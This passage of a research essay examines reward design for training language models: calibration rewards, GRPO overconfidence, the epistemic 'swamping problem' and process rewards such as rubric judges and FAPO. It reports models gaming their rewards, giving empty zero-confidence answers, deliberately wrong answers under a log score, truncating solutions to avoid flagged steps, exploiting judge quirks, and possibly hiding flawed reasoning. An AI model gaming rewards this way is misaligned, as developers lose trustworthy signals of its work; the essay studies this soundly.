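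p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be right still earns more, and the model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy.

With a 30% chance of being right, a model has an expected reward of 0.09 if it states a confidence of 0.3, and 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40 if it claims to be certain. Guessing therefore still earns slightly more than nothing on average, but only if the model labels it as a guess. In a single rollout, a model that claims certainty and happens to be right earns the full 1 point, slightly more than the 0.99 for a right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9. Bluffing still fails on average because each wrong answer then loses a full point.

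Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. These answers were always wrong, so the stated confidence was perfectly accurate.

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an accurate confidence has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a reward of 0. In a toy task with five options, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer nearly every time. The model trained with the Brier version made real predictions, and 34.4% of them were right. On real factual questions, however, the model trained with the logarithmic version did not collapse into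 giving deliberately wrong answers.

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on mathematics problems and on factual questions from HotpotQA, with some of the paragraphs needed to answer the factual questions removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

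| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

As the derivation predicts, the confidence term barely reduced accuracy on the kind of question used in training, and it greatly improved calibration. On other subjects, calibration errors were smaller than with the right-or-wrong reward but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

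A developer can train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right, which gives accurate confidence estimates without changing the first model's reward. Damani and colleagues also trained such a model, and its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics. This approach requires running two large models instead of one.

Comparisons between confidence rewards and abstention rewards have so far favoured whichever method the researchers were proposing. Damani and colleagues found that an abstention reward left the calibration error on HotpotQA at 0.31, but they had to tell that model never to abstain and then ask it to state its confidence, which it had not learned to do. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained with their penalties to one that answered only when its stated confidence was high enough, and theirs scored better whenever the scoring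 penalised errors. Each method seems to work better for the behaviour it trains.

### When a good judgement loses

A valid derivation in mathematics nearly always ends in the right answer, but good reasoning about a chance event often doesn't. When a forecaster correctly gives rain a 70% chance, it will still stay dry on about three days in ten. On the days it rains, someone who recklessly said 99% will get a better score.

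A proper scoring rule corrects for this on average, but only over many questions. With a mathematics problem, a developer can sample more rollouts, and the guesses will soon turn out to be correct less often than the derivations. More rollouts do not help with a single election or experiment, because the checker marks all of them against the same outcome. If the unlikely result happened, every sensible forecast scores worse than the reckless ones that favored it.

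Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested whether common algorithms cope with this. They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability of "yes". A very simple model had to state that probability, from 1% to 99%. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the answer that actually occurred. (The model could not choose which event to predict, so the logarithmic score's incentive to give wrong answers did not arise.)

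With GRPO, the model's predicted probability of "yes" ended up at 99% for every category where "yes" was more likely than not, and at 1% for every other category. Its calibration error was 0.24. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced errors of 0.005 or less, as did GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real biology experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in the cell. The model trained with standard GRPO had a calibration error of 0.29, while those trained with the three alternatives had errors of 0.04 or less. If a prediction above 50% counts as a "yes", all four models were right 67–68% of the time, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the overconfidence.

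A group of two rollouts shows how the division causes it. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one rollout's estimate is 70% while the other's is 90%. The table gives the advantage of the rollout with the 90% estimate.

| Outcome | Chance | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.13 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.08 | +0.40 |

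The logarithmic score discourages overconfidence because an overconfident forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. Without the division, the average is negative, so training discourages the 90% forecast. The division rescales both outcomes to the same size, so each rare, large loss counts no more than each frequent, small gain, and training favors the more extreme forecast.

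In larger groups the two outcomes do not become exactly equal, but the bias is in the same direction. Bereket and Leskovec calculate that this bias grows as the model becomes more overconfident, which pushes the forecasts further towards the extremes. Clipping had no noticeable effect. They also calculate a similar bias for the Brier score, though they did not train a model with it. Damani and colleagues had already left out the division when they trained a model with that score.

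### Calibrated shortcuts

Bereket and Leskovec point out that well-calibrated predictions don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning in the model's text. The derivation of the confidence reward doesn't refer to the model's reasoning, and p in the formula is the probability that the answer is right, however the model reached it.

Damani and colleagues' model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward affected calibration much more than the analysis did. When the researchers told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

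A model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 62% of the time and always states a confidence of 62%, its calibration error is zero. For the model trained on HotpotQA with the confidence reward, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Good calibration can even be a coincidence. The model trained on HotpotQA with the right-or-wrong reward stated 85–100% confidence on almost every question, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it was right about 90% of the time there.

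The confidence reward may even favour shortcuts more than an outcome reward does. In the earlier example, sound attempts were right 70% of the time, blind guesses 10% and the shortcut 95%. If the model states these probabilities accurately, the average reward for each habit is the square of its probability, which is 0.49 for sound attempts, 0.01 for blind guesses and 0.90 for the shortcut. Guessing now receives almost no reward, but the shortcut's lead over sound reasoning has grown from 0.25 to 0.41.

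The stated confidence of 95% is accurate only while the shortcut works. A network that recognised Covid X-rays by their source could have been well calibrated on the first data set and far too confident on the Spanish images.

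## Why pay for more than a true answer

A reward for accurate confidence discourages bluffing, but it still treats a shortcut and a sound derivation alike if both are right equally often. A developer who wants to treat them differently needs a reason to think a right answer is worth more when the model reached it well. Philosophers since Plato have looked for a similar reason to value knowledge above true belief. In his dialogue *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way.

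### The espresso argument

In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Zagzebski compares true beliefs to cups of espresso. People value a reliable espresso machine because they value good espresso, but a good cup doesn't taste better just because a reliable machine made it. Likewise, people value a reliable method because it tends to produce true beliefs, but once a belief is true, its reliable origin seems to add nothing to its value. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

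Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, asks whether anyone would pay more for one of two identical cups after learning that it came from the better machine. He sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some good, it adds no value to something that already has that good.
2. Reliability and the other merits of a belief's origin are valuable only as means to true belief.
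3. Therefore a true belief with these merits is no more valuable than one without them.

The argument applies to justification as well as reliability. Zagzebski quotes Laurence BonJour, a leading critic of reliabilism, who wrote that justification is in the end "only an instrumental value, not an intrinsic one".

Applied to training, the argument supports giving every right answer full reward. The valid division and the struck-out sixes both gave 1/4, and the two answers are equally correct. A companion argument supports giving a wrong answer no reward, however good the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis think anyone who accepts the first premise should also accept its mirror image, that a mere means adds no value where the good it leads to is missing. Justification would then be worthless whether a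 belief is true or false. Carter and Jarvis find this conclusion so implausible that they doubt the first premise. An outcome reward gives no credit for justification in either case, which puts the same conclusion into practice.

Zagzebski's own solution is to treat believing as more like acting than like making a product, because a good motive can make an act better. On her view, a person who reaches the truth out of love of truth deserves credit for it. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a dog can know where it buried a bone without any love of truth. Her solution would also be hard to use in training, because a developer would need to identify a language model's motives.

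### What a reliable method promises

Goldman and Olsson argue that reliability is valuable because it makes future true beliefs more likely. Suppose two drivers on their way to Larissa must choose correctly at two forks. Each has a navigation system, and both systems give the right direction at the first fork, so both drivers have a true belief about it. But if one system is right 95% of the time and the other 50%, the driver with the more reliable system is in a better position, with a 95% chance of getting the right direction at the second fork rather than an even chance.

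In general, a person who has reached a true belief by a reliable method is more likely to reach further true beliefs of a similar kind than a person who was right by luck. Goldman and Olsson say that this depends on four conditions, which usually hold:

- similar problems will come up again;
- the person will still have the method when they do;
- the person will tend to use it again if it seemed to work;
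- a method that is reliable in one situation will be reliable in similar ones.

If a problem comes up only once in a lifetime, the advantage disappears. Goldman and Olsson accept this because people also call money valuable, even though some owners have been killed because of it.

Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, adds that reliably formed beliefs last longer. An unreliable navigation system will eventually give the driver a wrong direction, and she will then doubt its earlier directions, including the correct ones. A bad cup of coffee, by contrast, does not make an earlier good cup worse. The longer life of reliably formed beliefs depends on the driver remembering which beliefs came from the system, which Olsson calls track-keeping.

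### Does the value belong to the cup or the machine?

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig rejects such replies. He argues that a true belief gains nothing from also being likely to be true, just as a beautiful painting gains nothing from also being likely to be beautiful. Goldman and Olsson answer with a choice between $1,000 and $1,000 plus a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another $1,000. The second option is clearly better because it offers a chance of more money, even though the ticket is valuable only because money is. A reliable method similarly offers a chance of more true beliefs.

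Kvanvig objects that people can cling dogmatically to lucky beliefs, and that any link between reliability and stability is highly contingent. Olsson replies that his claim is about what usually happens, so a few dogmatists do not refute it. The swamping argument, by contrast, uses no facts about how people live. If it were sound, reliability could not add value in any circumstances, so a single possible case where it does is enough to refute the argument.

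Pritchard objects, more simply, that although a reliable machine will make more good coffee, that is a reason to value the machine, not the cup. Olsson had argued that we can evaluate more than the cup. It is just as reasonable to compare having a true belief from a reliable method with having one from an unreliable method, and the first may be better even if the beliefs themselves are equally valuable. In a later survey, *The Value of Knowledge*, Olsson (2011) calls the extra value "indicator value", which something has because it is a sign of something good.

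Pritchard seems to be right about the cup, and Olsson about the situation. Their remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Pritchard also thinks knowledge has practical benefits that true belief lacks. He takes the swamping argument to show only that knowledge is no better than true belief from a purely epistemic point of view.

### A reward changes the machine

None of these philosophers discusses rewards for language models, so applying their arguments to training takes a further step. The developer already has the correct answer to every training question, because the checker needs it, so one more copy of "1/4" is of no use. The only reason to reward the rollout is that the update will change the model's future answers.

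Pritchard's objection then becomes a reason to care about the method, because if the forward-looking value belongs to the machine, it belongs to what a reward changes. The link is also stronger than in the navigation example. The driver's true belief is only a sign that she has a good system, whereas rewarding a model's answer makes the model more likely to use the same method again.

AI training meets three of Goldman and Olsson's conditions almost by design. Users will ask questions similar to the training questions, the model keeps what it has learned, and the update strengthens whatever earned a reward. The other condition, that a method reliable in one situation will be reliable in similar ones, can easily fail. For example, memorising an answer key is perfectly reliable on the training questions but useless on new ones.

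A defender of outcome rewards can accept all this and still see no need to reward justification. Over many rollouts, an outcome reward already favours methods that are usually right on the training questions, so rewarding justification as well adds a lasting benefit only if justification predicts success on other questions.

Whether it does depends on the questions that users ask. In the earlier example, sound attempts were right 70% of the time and the shortcut 95%. Suppose sound attempts do equally well on new questions, while the shortcut is right 95% of the time when its feature is present and 10% when it is missing. If the feature is present in a share x of new questions, the two methods do equally well when:

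0.95x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.70

This gives an x of about 0.71, so the shortcut produces more right answers than sound reasoning only if the feature appears in more than about 71% of users' questions. Below that, the outcome reward has strengthened the worse habit, and it would have been worth listening to a judge who could recognise the shortcut in the model's reasoning.

The experiments described earlier suggest that the predictive value of justification varies a good deal. In the train puzzles, anyone who saw that a model had only listed the eastbound trains could tell that its "rule" would fail on any new train. But in the *ContextRL* experiment, adding flawed reasoning to the training examples did little harm.

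This argument values justification only as a means, which also limits when a developer should reward it. Goldman prefers a different reply to the swamping problem, that people come to value reliable methods for their own sake because those methods regularly lead to truth. Pritchard answers that misers come to value money for its own sake in the same way, and that they are mistaken. A developer who kept rewarding careful-looking reasoning after it stopped leading to right answers would make the same mistake.

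### When is a second signal worth having?

Economists have studied a similar question about wages. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when an employer who cannot observe a worker's effort should base pay on anything besides the result. In one of his examples, the worker repairs a machine, and the result is how long the machine then runs, which depends on both care and luck. The employer may also learn which part eventually failed. For the same running time, the worker should then be paid more if that part was outside his control than if he was responsible for it.

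Let x be the result, y the additional signal and a the worker's effort. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y can be split like this:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The factor that contains y does not contain a, so someone who already knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. In every other case the signal is valuable, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to obtain and use. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

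Holmstrom's proof concerns workers who dislike both effort and risk. Pay that depends on results exposes them to bad luck, and a further signal about their effort lets the employer give the same incentive with less risk. The proof does not carry over directly to training, because a language model has no wage at risk. But a developer can still ask whether the written reasoning gives information about the model's method that the answer does not, which is Holmstrom's question with method in place of effort.

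Suppose 20% of rollouts use sound reasoning, and those rollouts reach the right answer 90% of the time. A judge approves 90% of the sound reasoning and 20% of the unsound reasoning that ends in a right answer. The table uses these invented numbers to show the probability that a right answer came from sound reasoning.

| What the developer knows | Unsound reasoning is right 25% of the time | Unsound reasoning is right 1% of the time |
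|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 47% | 96% |
| The answer is right and the judge approves | 80% | 99% |
| The answer is right and the judge objects | 10% | 74% |

When unsound reasoning often succeeds, as on a question with four options, the judge's verdict is very informative. When unsound reasoning rarely succeeds, a right answer is already good evidence of sound reasoning, and about three-quarters of the right answers the judge objects to are soundly reasoned. The verdict is still informative in Holmstrom's sense, but a developer who withheld the reward after every objection would mostly be penalizing sound reasoning. In Mang and colleagues' study, annotators found no flaw in 62% of correct mathematics answers, a figure between those in the two columns.

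Holmstrom points out that his result does not show how valuable a signal is, and reading reasoning costs money. He mentions that an employer could save money by looking for further information only when the result is bad, or only at random. For a developer worried about luck, it makes sense to adapt the first approach and read the reasoning only when the answer is right. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) also show that an informative signal can be worthless when limits on pay prevent the employer from acting on it. For instance, if a reward can only be 0 or 1, a mild doubt about a correct derivation may not change it.

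The comparison is weakest where the model can influence the signal. Holmstrom takes the relation between effort and signal as given, and a repairman cannot easily choose which part will fail. A language model, however, writes the text that the judge reads, so training can improve the text without improving the method. The verdict then becomes less informative than it was at the start of training.

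### Stated reasons or a good record

"Justification" can mean two different things here. Internalists hold that knowledge requires reasons that the believer is in some sense aware of. Externalists think that a reliable method can be enough, even if the believer knows nothing about it. Olsson notes that externalism fits the knowledge of animals and small children well, whereas many philosophers think that adult human knowledge requires something more.

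BonJour imagines a clairvoyant, Norman, who forms a belief about the President. On a simple externalist view, the reliability of Norman's power is enough to justify the belief. BonJour denies this because, as far as Norman can tell, the belief might be nothing more than a hunch.

An externalist trainer would give Norman the full reward. Such a trainer would judge the model's method by how often it succeeds over a wide range of questions, and would not need to read the reasoning. An internalist trainer would reward an answer only if the model could support it with reasons, so Norman would get no reward until he had reasons for his answer.

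The internalist's policy need not punish unfamiliar methods. Internalism requires believers to have reasons, and a proof by an unusual route still provides them. In practice, though, the judge has to understand those reasons. A judge that rejects whatever it cannot follow will penalise a sound but unfamiliar proof along with a muddled one, and the model will learn to reason in ways the judge already knows. A similar worry about human patterns of reasoning led DeepSeek's researchers to choose an outcome reward for R1-Zero.

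A model with a reliable ability that it cannot put into words would do worse under the internalist's reward. The reward would push it either to give up the ability or to attach a plausible derivation that played no part in producing the answer. In the second case, the reward would encourage a false account of how the model works.

Norman would also soon have excellent evidence for trusting his hunches if he wrote them down and compared them with the news. A developer who has tested him on thousands of questions has that evidence even if Norman does not. The externalist standard therefore seems better for deciding which methods to strengthen, provided the tests cover the kinds of question users will ask. Stated reasons are most useful to the developer where such tests are missing or too narrow, because they can reveal a method that is likely to fail on other questions.

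Checkable reasons also help users. Someone who receives a single answer from Norman has no record to consult and no way to check it. Olsson draws on Kant's distinction between conviction, which rests on grounds valid for everyone, and persuasion, which has "only private validity". Only conviction can properly be passed on to others. An answer that comes with checkable reasons lets the user judge it without trusting the model, which may be worth having even if it makes the model no more accurate.

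### Truth, knowledge and understanding

Some users want to know why an answer is right, which they cannot learn from the answer alone. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge treats truth, knowledge and understanding as three candidates for the ultimate aim of research, and thinks that the context determines which has priority. These aims can conflict, since a theory that helps people understand something may contain many falsehoods, and an accurate model may be too complex to understand. The "epistemic alignment problem" is how to give a machine learning system an objective that fits the aim of the research.

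One of Boge's cases is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists also want to know which forces determine the structure and how a protein folds so quickly. AlphaFold2's training objective mainly measured how far the predicted positions of atoms were from their true positions, and it did not reward information about the mechanism of folding. The system has added greatly to knowledge of protein structures, but it has not explained how proteins fold.

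Boge does not find this very worrying, because the researchers knowingly chose accuracy, prediction was one recognised part of the problem, and the knowledge they gained is valuable in itself. The system may also have learned something about the mechanism. When James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it single sequences along with decoy structures, its confidence closely tracked how near each decoy was to the real structure. It could not have used its usual evolutionary information for this, so they concluded it had learned an approximate energy function, which indicates how likely a protein is to take a given shape.

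He is more concerned about researchers who miss their aim without realising it. Particle physicists trained networks called autoencoders to compress and then rebuild images of ordinary particle jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. A badly rebuilt image was supposed to indicate an anomaly, and perhaps unknown physics. Early results were promising. Then Thorben Finke and colleagues trained the network on the anomalous jets instead and tested whether it could detect the ordinary ones. It failed, because the anomalous images were more complex, and a network that had learned to rebuild complex images could rebuild simple ones too. The physicists wanted knowledge of new phenomena, but their network's success depended on how complex the images were.

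The same outcome reward can lead to either situation. A developer who wants correct answers, and knows that the reward measures nothing else, has made the same kind of choice as AlphaFold2's designers. But if the developer takes rising accuracy as proof of sound reasoning, they may be in the physicists' position, and the mistake could go unnoticed until someone changes the questions.

The aim also determines how far the espresso argument applies. If users want only true answers, the model's reasoning is like the espresso machine, and good reasoning should be rewarded only to the extent that it makes later answers more likely to be true. If users want to understand why an answer is true, a correct explanation is part of what they asked for, and the argument gives no reason not to reward it.

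## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A developer who wants to reward good reasoning needs a way to recognise it. In early experiments with process rewards, which depend on the reasoning behind an answer, people graded each step. Language models now do most of this grading. They cost far less than people, but they make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

### Marking every step

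In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on the school word problems in GSM8K. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and counted wrong final answers and, separately, correct answers whose reasoning contained a major mistake.

The kind of feedback hardly affected the final answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers then generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. The model trained on answers alone still made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer. The rate was 3.8% for a model that had imitated human solutions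 and was then rewarded for correct steps.

Another of the paper's models did just as well without rewards for steps, so this result is weaker support for them than it looks. That model first imitated human solutions, then trained on final answers alone, and 3.7% of its solutions with correct answers contained a mistake. Good examples at the start may therefore have mattered more than rewards for steps. The percentages are also rough, because annotators checked only 200 solutions with correct answers per model and did not always agree. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if it counted when either did.

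Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model can learn to judge steps without step labels. They trained some models only to predict whether the final answer would be right, and these models' scores agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the outcome labels used in training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses a similar effect. It rewards a judge only for correct verdicts on whole solutions, and the judge also gets better at checking steps, because checking them helps it reach the right verdict.

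*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used far more human feedback on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60.

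This model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 solutions, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for the most common answer.

Part of the advantage came from not counting lucky answers as successes. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical solutions with different labels, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Labelling each step worked best, but labelling only the whole solution also worked better when the large model judged it than when the label came from checking the final answer. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, which the large model can reject but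 an answer check cannot.

The reward model was used only to choose among finished solutions. The model that wrote them was not trained on its scores, so it had no opportunity to learn what the reward model would fail to detect.

### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and then abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons given in DeepSeek's report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also thought using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task. Retraining the judge to keep up would have complicated the process.

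*DeepSeek-R1* adds that such rewards become easier to exploit as training continues. DeepSeek still used learned preference rewards in R1's last stage, after training with fixed rules had established the model's reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models can exploit the quirks of a process reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that learned judges of steps bring back a weakness that automatic answer checks had removed.

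Ding and colleagues tried a reward equal to the share of a solution's steps that came before the first error. Under this rule, a ten-step solution with an error in the ninth step earns 0.8, but it earns 1 if the model leaves out the last two steps and goes straight to the answer. Their model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about. Its accuracy improved at first and then stalled.

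If a model is rewarded when its reasoning looks justified, it can earn the reward with reasoning that only looks justified. More generally, penalising bad reasoning that a model writes down may teach the model to hide it.

### A marking scheme for each problem

Mang and colleagues tried to make the judge's task easier by giving it a rubric, a ten-point marking scheme, for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics. Its instructions included a sample rubric for a proof that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. The sample gave 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A student who proved only that the four sides were equal would lose points, because a rhombus also has four equal sides.

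The researchers instructed Gemini to allow any valid method and to describe specific actions instead of vague words like "rigor". Each rubric also had to address the kinds of flaw they had found earlier. A rubric might, for example, give points for checking that a divisor is not zero or for deriving each result from the steps before it. They discarded any problem on which Gemini's own answer was wrong.

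Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions. When people checked 1,320 of its scores, they judged 12 too high and 7 too low. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to reproduce these scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward:

R = 1 − |its score − Gemini's score| / 10

A score of 7 where Gemini gave 9 therefore earned 0.8. The resulting judge was better than a published process reward model at finding flawed positives (correct answers with at least one invalid step). But among solutions with correct answers, 17.6% of those it gave full marks were flawed.

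Finally, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to solve problems, using the judge's score divided by ten as the reward. They compared it with a copy trained the same way but with a right-or-wrong reward.

One test problem shows the kind of difference they hoped for. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where it started. The outcome-trained model undid six individual steps instead of six full applications, so it went back only two applications. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because applying the process twice returns any point to where it was. With five applications, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

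The rubric-trained model worked out that two applications cancel and concluded that six leave the point unchanged. It then miscalculated one point in an unnecessary final check. Both solutions count as flawed positives, but only the outcome-trained model was right by luck.

### Better reasoning or better marks?

The main measure was Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model scored 26.7% (about 8 of the 30 problems) and the rubric-trained model scored 62.6% (about 19). Miracle steps, in which a correct result appears without a valid derivation, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

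Gemini had written the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the judge, and decided which solutions passed this test. The rubric-trained model might therefore have learned to write what Gemini scores highly rather than to reason well. To check for this, people graded correct answers from both models. Gemini's verdicts matched theirs 88.4% of the time for the rubric-trained model and 87.9% for the other. Gemini missed the flaws in 1 solution from the rubric-trained model and 8 from the other, so it does not seem to have favoured the rubric-trained model.

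The final answers give further evidence that does not depend on Gemini. Ordinary Pass@1024, which checks only the final answer, rose from 57.9% to about 84%. Lucky guesses can inflate that figure, but the rubric-trained model also did better with fewer attempts, when guessing helps less.

The evidence that training with rubrics removed flawed reasoning is weaker. People found about 150 flawed solutions from each model, among 403 correct answers from the outcome-trained model and 457 from the rubric-trained one. The flawed share fell from 38% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell from 46% to 45% when Gemini graded the same answers. Training with rubrics seems to have added soundly reasoned answers without removing many flawed ones.

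The fall in miracle steps is less impressive than it looks, because Mang and colleagues counted types of error only in solutions that had not received full marks from Gemini. A model trained to earn full marks will have more of its solutions left out of that count, along with any miracle steps in them. Among the remaining solutions, errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers think the model's more detailed reasoning gave it more chances to make mistakes.

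It is also unclear how much the rubrics contributed. A rubric written by a much stronger model contains information about how to solve the problem, and the researchers did not test Gemini as a judge without rubrics. They note that their judge stayed fixed while the solver improved, so the judge might undervalue new but valid ways of reasoning.

### Middle marks for flawed successes

Ding and colleagues kept the check on the final answer and added a judge that assesses the reasoning only when the answer is correct. Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer.

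Ding and colleagues had first tried giving flawed successes a reward of −1, the same as wrong answers. This eventually produced a better model than the ordinary outcome reward, but early progress was slower. On a question that a model can hardly ever solve, a flawed success may be its best rollout, and rewarding it moves the model towards answers that are at least correct. They call such successes stepping stones, useful until the model can produce sound solutions.

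With a reward of 0, a flawed success can score above or below the average for rollouts on the same question. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains 1 sound success, 2 flawed successes and 5 wrong answers. The mean reward is (1 + 0 − 5)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.707, so a flawed success has an advantage of 0.5/0.707, or about +0.71. Later in training, a group for the same question might contain 5 sound successes, 2 flawed successes and 1 wrong answer. The mean is then +0.5, and a flawed success has an advantage of about −0.71.

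| Rollout | Early group, outcome reward | Early group, FAPO | Later group, outcome reward | Later group, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1.29 | +2.12 | +0.38 | +0.71 |
| Flawed but correct | +1.29 | +0.71 | +0.38 | −0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.77 | −0.71 | −2.65 | −2.12 |

FAPO switches from encouraging flawed successes to discouraging them when sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones, however many flawed ones there are. The switch happens separately for each question, so training can still encourage flawed successes on hard questions after it has begun to discourage them on easy ones. If a group has no sound rollouts, FAPO gives the same advantages as an outcome reward.

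FAPO therefore also cannot distinguish a useful stepping stone from a shortcut. If a shortcut works on a question where the model has no sound approach, FAPO will fully reinforce the shortcut until the model begins to produce sound solutions.

The best time to switch may be earlier than Ding and colleagues assumed. In a test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with the outcome reward and 36.8 with standard FAPO. It scored 39.6 with a harsher version that began to discourage flawed successes once there was one sound rollout for every two wrong ones.

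They used the standard version for their larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the model's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that had flawed reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

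FAPO also raised the model's score on the LiveCodeBench programming problems from 28.6% to 33.6%, although all the training questions were about mathematics. These gains in accuracy are modest, but they don't depend on a judge of reasoning.

Qwen3-32B, the model that measured the flawed shares, had also labelled the examples used to train FAPO's judge, so the two are likely to share blind spots. When people read 20 correct answers per test from each model, they found flaws in 15 of 60 after training with outcome rewards and 9 of 60 after FAPO. The difference is in the same direction, but the samples are too small to rule out chance. The improvement was smallest on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice test, where flawed successes were most common.

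### Judges that find too much fault

Before training their own judge, Ding and colleagues tested existing ones and found that many were too critical. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of flawed solutions, but 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. These judges often flagged solutions for trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction.

False alarms can be especially harmful on questions the model has mastered. Suppose all eight rollouts are sound and the judge wrongly flags one. An outcome reward would produce no update, because all the answers are right. Under FAPO, the flagged rollout gets an advantage of −√7 (about −2.65), and the model becomes less likely to repeat a good solution. If the flaw is real, FAPO corrects an error that an outcome reward would have left alone.

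Judges can also be right by luck, because a judge asked only whether a solution contains an error will often answer correctly without having found one. Ding and colleagues therefore had their judge name the step where the first error occurs. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly flagged a flawed solution, they subtracted from its reward the distance between the step it named and the actual one, divided by the number of steps. For example, it received 0.7 for naming step 7 of 10 when the first error was in step 4.

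After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. It did slightly better overall than Qwen3-32B, the much larger model that had labelled its training data. The solver improved more when Ding and colleagues used the trained model as the judge in FAPO instead of the untrained version. Using the judge added less than 20% to the training time.

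*ContextRL* shows its judge a complete reference solution instead of only the final answer, which makes it easier to notice an invented detail or a missing step. The reference may also lead the judge to mark down valid solutions that use a different method, so Mang and colleagues told Gemini to allow for any valid method.

### Rewarding reasoning that the model uses

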